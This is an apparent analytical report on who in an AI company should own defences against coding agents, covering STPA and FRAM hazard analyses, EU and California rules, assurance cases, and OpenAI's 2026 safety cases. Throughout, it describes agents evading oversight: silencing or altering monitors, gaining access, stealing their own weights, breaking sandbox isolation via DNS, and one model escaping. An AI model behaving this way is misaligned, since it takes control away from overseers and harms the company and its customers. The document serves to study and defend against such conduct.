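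Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how a particular decision could go wrong. Carlucci and colleagues identified eight hazards, one of which is that the safeguards no longer match the deployed model's abilities or autonomy. This could happen suddenly if a company replaced its coding agent with a more capable one and kept the old monitor.

The analyst starts with the losses to avoid, which here include losing human control over the company's code, and then turns the hazard into requirements. The safeguards must match the model's abilities at all times. If they fall behind, the company must notice and either strengthen them or limit what the model may do. If harm has already occurred, the company must halt the model, audit what it did while the safeguards were behind, and keep it off until someone has validated them.

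The study includes a diagram of who controls what. It shows a software engineer, the AI agent and a body called Safety and Security Oversight, with the company's code at the bottom. Both the engineer and the oversight body can shut the agent down.

The analyst then asks how each command could cause harm. Someone may fail to give it, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or not long enough. For the oversight body's shutdown command, the researchers single out the danger of giving it too late, after the agent has produced something harmful.

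The last step is to look for causes of a late or missing command. The officer on duty may recognise the problem but need someone's approval, or the alert may be waiting in a queue. The engineer and the oversight body may also each assume that the other is dealing with it, so the command never comes.

A shutdown is in time only if

detection time + decision time + shutdown time < time until harm

The study uses a delay of about 30 minutes before human review, a figure from OpenAI's account of its monitoring. If approval then takes 20 minutes and the shutdown takes one, an agent that acts every ten seconds would complete about 300 actions in those 51 minutes. A faster monitor would shorten only the first delay. To remove the 20 minutes, the company would have to let the officer on duty act without approval. This costs almost nothing but has to be agreed in advance.

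Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 such scenarios for 22 unsafe commands and then group them into more general types. But their diagram puts safety and security in one box. It can show that action from that box came too late, but not that two teams inside it disagreed about what to do.

### How ordinary work weakens the controls

Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for danger in a system where nothing has failed. They list the activities that make up the work, what each one needs from the others, and how each varies on ordinary days, then look for small variations that could combine to create danger.

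The study's version has six activities, including writing code with the agent, reviewing its changes and monitoring it. Another, setting the policies, affects all the daily work. Over several months, managers grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, engineers delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers get more code to read in the same hours. Each change may be sensible, but the same pressure to work faster causes them all, so all the controls weaken together.

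Suppose that four independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and that after a year of such changes each misses 20%. The share that gets past all four rises from

0.1⁴ = 0.0001 to 0.2⁴ = 0.0016

which is sixteen times as many. The person in charge of any one check would see it get only twice as bad, and might consider that acceptable. Someone has to be responsible for the combined figure. The shared pressure is a slow common-cause failure.

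FRAM also shows how an agent can acquire influence that nobody gave it. As the agent's code, tests and documentation accumulate, people come to judge its later work by them. Reviewers tend to read the agent's explanation along with the code, so they may check whether the change does what the agent intended rather than whether the change is a good idea. Even if a company assigns every test to a human owner, the agent may have written most of them.

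None of these patterns requires a hostile agent. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent deliberately evading its monitor would violate this assumption. FRAM is therefore good for finding careless drift, but poorly suited to deciding who should guard against an insider.

### How far the findings go

The researchers point out that a job with no publicly named owner may have one inside the company. They had no access to internal records, so they couldn't tell which gaps were real. They also didn't rank the gaps by severity. Other analysts working from the same documents could draw the system differently and find other hazards.

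The generic company may also look better than any real one. If one developer describes its sandboxes and another describes its code review, the generic company has both. The public record was also limited. Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) found no public control plan at Anthropic or OpenAI, although Google DeepMind has since published its roadmap. In its August plan, OpenAI promises clearer authority to pause a run, which would fill one of the gaps.

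The study's reference list cites the EU code of practice's chapter on transparency, which may also be an oversight, because the chapter on safety and security is the one that assigns responsibility for managing risk and responding to serious incidents.

### How the EU code divides the work

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to meet those duties, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary. The code's safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. The fifth covers safety measures, and the sixth covers security measures.

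Safety measures mostly concern how a model behaves and who can use it. They include cleaning its training data, filtering its inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and releasing it to vetted users first. Security measures protect the model and its physical infrastructure against unauthorised access, release and theft. Each company must specify which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This minimum is a modest, public version of the nuclear industry's confidential design basis threat.

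Most US government definitions of insider threat leave open whether an AI model can be one. The code explicitly includes models, defining insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, and it also counts accidental leaks of a model. A model is therefore an insider threat if it sabotages training or copies its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) out of the company. The required protections include background checks on staff and sandboxes around models.

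This still leaves AI control split between the two commitments. Sandboxes count as security, but monitoring a model's outputs and preventing it from undermining its other safety measures count as safety. If an agent tried to switch off its monitor and then, a few minutes later, steal its own weights, the first act would fall under the safety commitment and the second under the security commitment. The agent that copied 4,000 customer records is harder to place, because the security commitment protects the company's models and not its customers' data.

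A company also doesn't have to apply the security commitment to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model, but less sense for sabotage, because a weaker model with access to the company's systems can still damage them. The safety commitment still applies to the weaker model, but it doesn't list sandboxes among its examples.

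### Whom the code makes responsible

The code doesn't appoint one person for safety and another for security. It divides responsibility for all serious risks from a model into four roles, and a company that fills them as described can presume that it has met the requirement:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run the risky activities, such as the head of research or of product, own the risks and manage the response to serious incidents.
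- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and must not also run research or product development.
- An internal auditor, or someone in a similar position, checks whether the measures are adequate.

Keeping the chief risk officer out of research is sensible, because someone who must deliver a model on time has a reason to play down a warning. But the code puts the head of research or product, who has the most to lose from a pause, in charge of responding to serious incidents. It doesn't specify who decides if the chief risk officer disagrees. The board's committee could presumably do so, but not within half an hour, which might be all the time there is to stop a fast agent.

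At the operational level, the code calls for "a security team" to watch for intrusion alerts and handle breaches. It specifies no equivalent team for the safety measures, so a company could follow the code closely and still have nobody on call who understands the model.

The code also sets different reporting deadlines for different kinds of incident. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property. If an agent wipes a customer's database, the company may have five days or 15, depending on whether this was a cyberattack. Waiting for the safety and security teams to agree would be unwise, because an initial report can leave some questions open. The company can meet the shorter deadline and correct the classification later.

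### What California leaves to the company

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became law in September 2025. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, which the law doesn't sort into safety and security.

The topics covered by the law include protecting unreleased model weights from "internal or external parties" and the risk from a company's internal use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight. It is unclear whether a model can itself be an "internal party". If it can't, a model that steals its own weights would still come under internal use, so the company has to deal with it in either case, but the law doesn't make clear which department should do so.

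| | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | Security | A cybersecurity topic in the framework |
| Monitoring of a model's behaviour | Safety | Part of managing risk from internal use |
| Theft by the model itself | An insider threat, so security | Not clearly classified |
| Who is responsible | Types of executive, a board committee and an auditor | The company decides |
| Deadline for reporting | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

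SB 53 does not name a responsible officer. It requires only "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out its framework. This flexibility has some value because large companies differ in structure. But the law also allows a penalty of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, and the state can more easily enforce a promise that a named officer will review every sandbox rule each month than a promise of "appropriate oversight". The penalty may therefore discourage companies from including the details that Carlucci and colleagues couldn't find.

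No one is assigned responsibility for pausing a model, partly because of a political choice. SB 53 succeeded a vetoed bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, and the new law left it out. Late in the process, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and made the summaries of internal-use risk confidential, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The public therefore won't learn from those summaries who is in charge.

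The two sets of rules can also lead to different results for the same event. If the Hugging Face intrusion counted as a serious breach, a company that had signed the EU code would have had five days to report it after learning that its model was involved. Under SB 53, an incident without deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage counts only if the model deceived its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Whoever decides whether to report therefore needs security staff to establish what the agents reached and someone who studies models to judge whether the agents were being deceptive.

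Job descriptions also affect whistleblower protection. SB 53's new protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear whether that includes an engineer who maintains a sandbox. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, but if a company makes no one responsible for a defence, it is less certain who can safely complain about it.

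### Giving the job to the security team

A security team already manages the networks, passwords and access rights that an agent would have to get past. It has people on call at night and experience with opponents who adapt. The EU code's treatment of sandboxes also supports making the security team responsible. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, presents sandboxes to its members as one of the code's protections against insiders. If a company has to choose today, the security team is probably the quickest to put in charge.

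A company's security team may be preparing for a weaker opponent than an AI agent. In the documents behind the study by Carlucci and colleagues, the protections are meant to stop non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, while sophisticated insiders are outside the threat model. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws, so it would be odd to call them unsophisticated. A security team that took on defence against AI agents without revising its threat model could meet all its targets and still fail to stop an agent.

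Security staff may also be slow to see why an agent misbehaves. Revoking a password doesn't correct a badly worded instruction or a behaviour the model learned in training. The security team would have to pass such cases to another team, which might give them little attention if it has no formal responsibility for them.

### Giving the job to the safety team

People who study models are better placed to notice when safeguards no longer match a model's abilities, because they measure those abilities. They know how models cheat on tests and how far to trust a model's written reasoning. They can also work on the cause of bad behaviour by changing the model's training or instructions.

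But a safety team usually doesn't run the firewall, so it has to ask whoever does if it wants to block a connection. It may also be tempted to take security for granted, as the IEC's guide advised.

The team would also sometimes have to oversee its own work, because some of the company's riskiest runs are safety tests, like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. A team that needs the result has a reason to let the test finish. The team may also sit inside the research department, whose head has models to deliver. The EU code tries to avoid much the same conflict of interest by keeping the chief risk officer out of research.

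### A joint owner who can settle conflicts

The remaining option is to give one senior person authority over both teams' defences. Suppose an alert suggests that an agent has been hiding files while it moves a customer database. Security wants to stop the agent, the safety researchers want to watch it for another hour, and the engineers warn that stopping halfway will corrupt the data. Ladkin asked where anyone would resolve such contradictions, and under this arrangement the company at least has someone who can.

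Some company rules already cross the boundary between control and security. The Future of Life Institute notes that under OpenAI's framework, a "High" rating for a model's hacking ability triggers safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model widely internally. The people who assess hacking ability therefore have to work with the people who design those safeguards, and somebody has to make sure that they do. Outsiders are unlikely to care which team was at fault for a failure. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges gaps in the company's "safety and security infrastructure" as though it were one thing.

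A joint owner can easily become a bottleneck. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months, roughly seven a day. One executive couldn't investigate them all and still do other work. Few people know both fields well, as the Japanese suppliers found, so the owner would have to rely on advisers who may disagree. Staff might also watch less carefully once they know someone more senior is responsible.

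Another objection to joint ownership comes from the study's analysis of drift. If one person can relax the sandbox, the monitor and the code review, then pressure from a bad quarter or an impatient chief executive can weaken all three, and the joint owner would be a common cause of failure. Separate teams are less convenient, but a manager who wants to loosen every defence has to persuade more than one of them.

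The best arrangement is probably a single owner, shared by the control and security teams, with limited powers. One named person from either team would maintain the rules for each defence. The owner would settle conflicts and be accountable for how well the defences work together, but could not loosen a rule unless the person who maintains it agreed. Anyone on call could pause an agent, but only the owner or a deputy could restart it. This reverses the pattern that Carlucci and colleagues found in public documents, where the authority to expand is clearer than the authority to stop. The deputy is important because OpenAI's alerts came at weekends, when the owner may be away.

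Staff will sometimes pause agents that were doing nothing wrong. If this happens often, engineers may start trying to bypass those staff, and the study lists such a loss of trust among its causes of later failures. The owner should therefore review mistaken pauses and adjust the triggers, without punishing whoever acted on them. A start-up with ten employees can't fill all these positions, but it can still write down who may stop an agent and make sure that person isn't also the one with a deadline to meet.

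## Joining safety and security in one assurance argument

Whoever is responsible for a company's defences must also be able to show that they work together. The evidence is usually scattered, because the security team knows whether the access controls work and the people who study models know what an agent might try. Engineers have tried to combine such evidence in an assurance case, either as a single argument or as two that refer to each other.

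### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case begins with a claim, for example that an infusion pump gives patients the dose a nurse has set. The evidence might be 500 test runs in which a pump did so. These runs alone prove little about the pumps in a hospital, which may have different software. The argument connecting the runs to the claim is that the tests covered the doses nurses use and that the hospital's pumps run the same software as the tested pump.

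Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, trace this pattern to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who called the connecting reason a "warrant". In their example, they split the claim that a device such as a pump works properly into two smaller claims, that it works when the hospital installs it and that it will go on working. The claim about installation depends on the settings, the users' training and the quality of the device that the hospital bought. Nobody evaluates every device, so the claim about quality depends on an evaluation of one sample and on the supplier delivering equivalent devices.

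If the supplier later changes a chip, a reviewer can see that the equivalence claim is in doubt, along with every claim that depends on it. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that equivalence is hard to establish even after "small" changes to digital systems.

Nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms need explicit safety cases, but security specialists have less experience with such cases. In *From Safety Cases to Security Cases*, Hawkins, Alexander and Kelly (2017) found some promising experiments with security cases but no wide use. None of the differences between the two fields looked insurmountable to them. A company that wants to join safety and security may therefore start with a structured argument for safety and only a folder of test reports and certificates for security.

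### SafSec and a single body of evidence

Some systems, especially military ones, need approval from both a safety authority and a security authority. *SafSec* (Lautieri, Cooper and Jackson, 2005) looks for what the two kinds of assurance have in common. The British method of the same name aimed to produce one body of evidence that would satisfy both authorities. It starts with a single risk assessment, which treats accidents and attacks as different causes of loss. Designers choose measures against those risks, and assessors then certify the system module by module, so that a change to one module needn't mean reassessing the whole system.

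An aircraft computer might run both a flight-control program and a program that holds secret mission data. The company can pay for one set of tests to check that neither program can read or change the other's memory. If the tests pass, they show the safety authority that a fault in the mission program can't corrupt the flight controls, and they show the security authority that the flight-control program can't read the secrets.

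The two authorities may still want different tests. Injecting random faults is a fair way to check whether programs interfere with each other by accident, but a security assessor would want a skilled person to try to defeat the separation. That person might find that the mission program's timing reveals something about its data, which a test of memory access would miss. The shared evidence would then cover less than it first seemed to.

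Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, found that no unified method had been widely adopted fourteen years after SafSec. They blamed the methods' reliance on simplifications that don't hold in real projects. This is evidence against unified methods in general more than against SafSec, which they mention only in passing.

### Rechecking a safety case for attack

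Bloomfield and colleagues start from a safety case that already exists and revise it in four steps:

1. Write the case as claims, arguments and evidence.
2. Ask how an attack could affect each claim.
3. Look for security controls that could support the affected claims.
4. Work out how those controls would change the design, and go through the case again.

The hazards stay the same, since an overdose is equally dangerous whatever caused it, but their likelihood may change because the engineers can no longer assume that everyone who deals with the pump means well.

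| Original claim | What the engineers must add |
|---|---|
| The pump works properly in the hospital | Who might attack it and with what resources; whether it leaks useful information or helps someone attack other devices |
| The delivered pump matches the evaluated one | Whether someone could have tampered with it on the way |
| The developers have dealt with the product's flaws | Whether a development tool could insert malicious code or deliberately hide a finding |
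| The pump will go on working | Whether the hospital can detect attacks and respond, and how long the defences will last as attackers improve |

Bloomfield and colleagues support the revised claims with security controls from a catalogue published by NIST. For example, to support the claim that staff have configured the pump correctly, the hospital needs to control user accounts and give each user only the access they need. It also needs to separate duties so that nobody can make a dangerous change alone. The catalogue is a convenient checklist, but the case also needs evidence that each control works, as the Saudi refinery's badly configured firewall shows.

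They also developed an eight-step risk assessment to run alongside the revision. Analysts describe the system and who might threaten it, do a preliminary analysis, and then focus on specific attacks with large consequences. Near the end, they ask whether the design basis threats are still the right ones. This gives the team a chance to notice omissions, such as the cockpit door's threat model leaving out the pilot.

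The device is an illustration, not a field trial, but it indicates how much work the approach can involve. A significant part of the safety case had to address security explicitly, and parts of the design had to change substantially. *Security-Informed Safety*, by Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, also applies the approach to smart devices (instruments that contain their own software).

The main weakness of the revised case is that it goes out of date quickly, because attackers learn new methods while the pump stays the same. The hospital may therefore have to replace a pump that still works perfectly. It is also hard to say when the defences are good enough. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) describes the usual rule in Britain and Australia, under which a company may stop reducing a risk once the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.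 To show that defences against attacks meet this rule, someone has to estimate how many attacks an extra control would prevent. Bloomfield and colleagues call such a demonstration "problematical".

### Two arguments with fixed meeting points

Johnson and Kelly would let the safety and security teams keep separate arguments, processes and experts, but fix the points at which they must exchange information. The teams begin by agreeing on terms and a common structure for their arguments. For this structure, Johnson and Kelly took principles from software safety standards and rewrote them for security. For example, developers must preserve the intent of a security requirement when they break it down into detailed tasks, and the confidence they need depends on how much the software contributes to the system's risk.

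The teams then record links between items in the two arguments. If a flaw in the pump's wireless connection could cause an overdose, the entry for the flaw links to the entry for the overdose. When the security team learns that the flaw is easier to exploit than it thought, the link prompts the safety team to reassess the overdose risk. The framework also includes rules for restricting what each team can see.

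The case for keeping the teams separate is mostly practical. Security teams are often much smaller than safety teams, so they can't attend every meeting that a joint method requires. One method for comparing designs typically takes four days. Johnson and Kelly also doubt that a specialist in one field should judge effects in the other without help, because people who know little about a subject tend to be overconfident about it.

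Their 2019 paper describes the benefits they expected but reports no trial. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework(SSAF)* (Johnson, Kelly and Gheraibia, 2020) followed it with an implementation for IEC 61508 and the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products. The implementation used a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which new information about one item changes the estimates for others. *AQUAS* (Favaro, Mazzini and colleagues, 2018) describes a European project that was experimenting with a similar idea, which it called "interaction points".

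The framework depends on people recording the right links. If nobody links the wireless flaw to an overdose, both teams can keep their own arguments up to date while the pump becomes more dangerous. Fixed meetings also delay communication. If the teams meet every 30 days, the safety team will hear about a flaw discovered at a random time 15 days later on average. The teams should therefore share serious discoveries immediately.

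### An argument that runs in a circle

All three proposals predate today's AI agents. An infusion pump doesn't rewrite the evidence in its own safety case, but a coding agent may work on the very systems that its safety case relies on. Suppose a company wants to show that such an agent can't delete its customers' backups. Its argument might go like this:

1. The agent can't delete the backups, because a monitor would block the attempt.
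2. The monitor is intact, because the agent's access rights don't let it change the monitor.
3. The company's systems enforce those rights, because the agent hasn't altered the code that does so.
4. The agent hasn't altered that code, because the monitor would have reported it.

The last step assumes the monitor is intact, which the argument was supposed to establish. People could easily miss this if the claims about the monitor were in the safety case and the claims about access were in the security case, because each team would see a reasonable argument that cited the other team's work. Britain's standards body lists a similar problem in industry under the heading "Perfect safety is assumed by security side and vice versa" (BSI, 2025).

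A circular argument can have a true conclusion, but the company cannot tell from a clean report whether it does. The monitor may be intact, the access rights enforced and the code unaltered. All three claims could also be false, because an agent that altered the code and gave itself more access could also change the monitor so that it reports nothing.

The effect on the evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has altered the code, and that an agent which did so would also silence the monitor. A clean report is then certain whether or not the agent has altered anything. The chance of an alteration, given a clean report, is

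(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.01

so the report has told the company nothing. Now suppose that an engineer compares the code with a copy on a computer that the agent has never been able to reach, and that this would reveal 95% of alterations. If the two match, the chance falls to

(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. One such comparison is worth more than a year of clean reports from a monitor that the agent could have changed.

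### When two arguments may lean on each other

Forbidding every mutual dependence would be too strict, because the monitor does help protect the access system and the access system does protect the monitor. Computer scientists handle such dependences with assume-guarantee reasoning, which lets them check the parts of a system separately. Under its contract, each part guarantees a stated result if its surroundings behave in a stated way. Gleirscher and Kugele describe contracts as a practical way to include assumptions about a system's environment in its specification.

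However, two contracts that each assume the other's guarantee don't by themselves establish either guarantee. Two suppliers who each promise to deliver after the other has delivered can both keep their promises without delivering anything. Similarly, "the monitor is intact if the rights are enforced" and "the rights are enforced if the monitor is intact" are both true when the agent has defeated both the monitor and the enforcement of rights.

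The remedy is to put the claims in order, so that each relies only on something established earlier or on independent evidence. Let U(*n*) mean that the code enforcing access rights is unaltered at the start of day *n*, and E(*n*) that the rights are enforced throughout that day. The company then needs to show that

- U(0) is true, because engineers installed the code from a checked copy before the agent had any access.
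- If U(*n*) is true, so is E(*n*), because unaltered code enforces the rights.
- If E(*n*) is true, so is U(*n* + 1), because an agent held to its rights can't alter the code.

U(0) implies E(0), E(0) implies U(1), U(1) implies E(1), and so on for every later day. The rights and the code still depend on each other, but the argument is no longer circular. If engineers also checked the monitor at the start, and the access rights are the only barrier between the agent and the monitor, then the monitor also stays intact each day.

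If the agent's ordinary work includes maintaining the access code, the third statement in the argument is false, because the agent can alter the code without exceeding its rights. The company would have to take that work away from the agent or have someone else check every change. The argument can also fail during an update. If engineers replace the monitor and the access system in the same release, they are counting on each to catch mistakes in the other before either has been checked. They should update one, check it, and then update the other.

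The evidence for the starting point also has to be independent of the agent in practice. Another copy of the agent might share its aims, so it can't provide an independent check, and a check that runs through a service the agent maintains makes the argument circular again. The chain of evidence has to end with something the agent couldn't have influenced, such as an engineer comparing files on a separate computer. That check could still go wrong, but a reviewer can see what the company is relying on and question it.

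The daily steps aren't certain either. Suppose the agent has a 0.1% chance each day of finding a way around its access rights, and that once it does, it keeps control. The chance that the argument still holds after a year is

0.999^365 ≈ 0.69

If engineers make an independent check every week, and the check catches and reverses any alteration, each week starts from a sound position. The chance that the argument still holds at the end of a given week is

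0.999^7 ≈ 0.993

The checks limit how long the company can trust an argument after it has failed. They don't prevent the agent from getting through, and it may do harm before the next check.

### OpenAI's safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases for its own models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, proposes that the company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for them. It acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in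 new and complex ways at each level of capability.

In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied the company's risk process to models it had released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. A safety case for training would start formal review earlier, before anyone used the model for ordinary work.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, covers a model from research, through use by the company's staff, to release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. If the evidence doesn't meet the standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. An internal safety advisory group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

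The assumptions change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model's alignment. When staff start using a model for real work, it leaves isolation and can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, monitoring and classifiers. The risk of a circular argument is greater at this stage, because the source code the model can reach might include its own safeguards.

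OpenAI has published a fair amount about how it tests its security assumptions. Groups of its strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment. The company has also described one failure of that isolation. On 20 September an agent in training used a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

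This incident is more encouraging about the monitoring than about the response. The claim that the model had no internet access was false, but the argument for safety didn't depend on that claim alone. Most of the delay came after someone had started looking into it. OpenAI now has a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever program a researcher is running. The output also stops if that system breaks down, so the safety case doesn't have to assume that the system always works.

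A safety case also has to establish things that seem too obvious to check, such as whether the monitor is running. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped in July. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A safety case that relied on the monitor to raise an alert would have failed for that model, however good the monitor was. The newer monitoring, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, adds about 20% to the computing power needed, so there will be some temptation to leave it off.

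An outsider would want to know who confirmed that the model couldn't have changed each safeguard, and how. OpenAI has started to bring in assessors who might answer such questions. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said he would grant. Assessors who see only what the company selects can still find mistakes in an argument, but they are less able to provide independent evidence for the assumption it starts from.

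### One argument or two

Until recently, companies had little guidance on how to structure a joint argument. SISWG's *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from a British working group of safety specialists, offers a framework for one. Whether an AI company should write one argument or two linked ones depends partly on how often its systems change.

A single argument is cheaper to write if the same evidence serves both purposes. Suppose that safety evidence takes 100 working days to prepare and security evidence 60, and that 30 of those days produce evidence both can use. One argument takes 130 days and two take 160. But a single argument may be slower to revise, because more people have to review each change. If a security update takes five days to work through the single argument, but two and a half days with separate arguments, including the exchange between teams, the initial saving disappears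 after

30 / (5 − 2.5) = 12 updates

Most of the saving would last for years with a pump updated once a year, but would be gone within a year at an AI company that changes its agents every month.

A single assurance argument can use both safety and security evidence, even though they differ in kind. Safety engineers often have failure rates, while security specialists have the results of attempted break-ins and judgements about who might attack. Johnson and Kelly object to forcing these into one measure of risk, because that discards information about uncertainty. The argument doesn't need such a measure, because it can keep the failure rates in one branch and the attack tests in another, as long as its reviewers include people who understand each.

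Secrecy is a better reason to have two arguments. Safety certification calls for an open argument, and Johnson and Kelly point out that this can show attackers a system's weaknesses. An AI company also has to consider that the agent might read the argument, just as it might read published details of incidents. With separate arguments, the company can show the safety case to many people and restrict the details of the access system to a few.

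The open safety case would still need a claim such as "the agent can't change the monitor". It should at least state who verified that claim, when, and against which kinds of attack. Otherwise readers would have no way to check it, just as safety engineers had no way to check the IEC's "security environment", which they were expected to assume. At least one independent reviewer also needs permission to read both arguments in full, because no one else could detect circular reasoning that passes through the restricted part.

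Security evidence also expires quickly, which is another reason to favour separation. According to Johnson and Kelly, several major security patches can come out in the time it takes to reanalyse the whole system. A company that replaces its agent with a more capable model has, in effect, replaced the attacker in its threat model. Each security claim should therefore have an expiry date and a list of events that end it early, such as a new model or an unexplained failure of the monitor. When a claim lapses, the agent should lose any permission that depended on it until someone renews the evidence. This will sometimes interrupt useful work, but keeping the permission would mean relying on evidence the company has already declared out of date.

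Two linked arguments are probably better for a large AI company, mainly because the security evidence changes often and few people should see all of it. The joint owner of the defences would have to make sure that someone traces the links from beginning to end and checks for circular reasoning. A start-up with one agent and ten employees would do better with a single short argument, since the same two people would otherwise write both the safety and security arguments.
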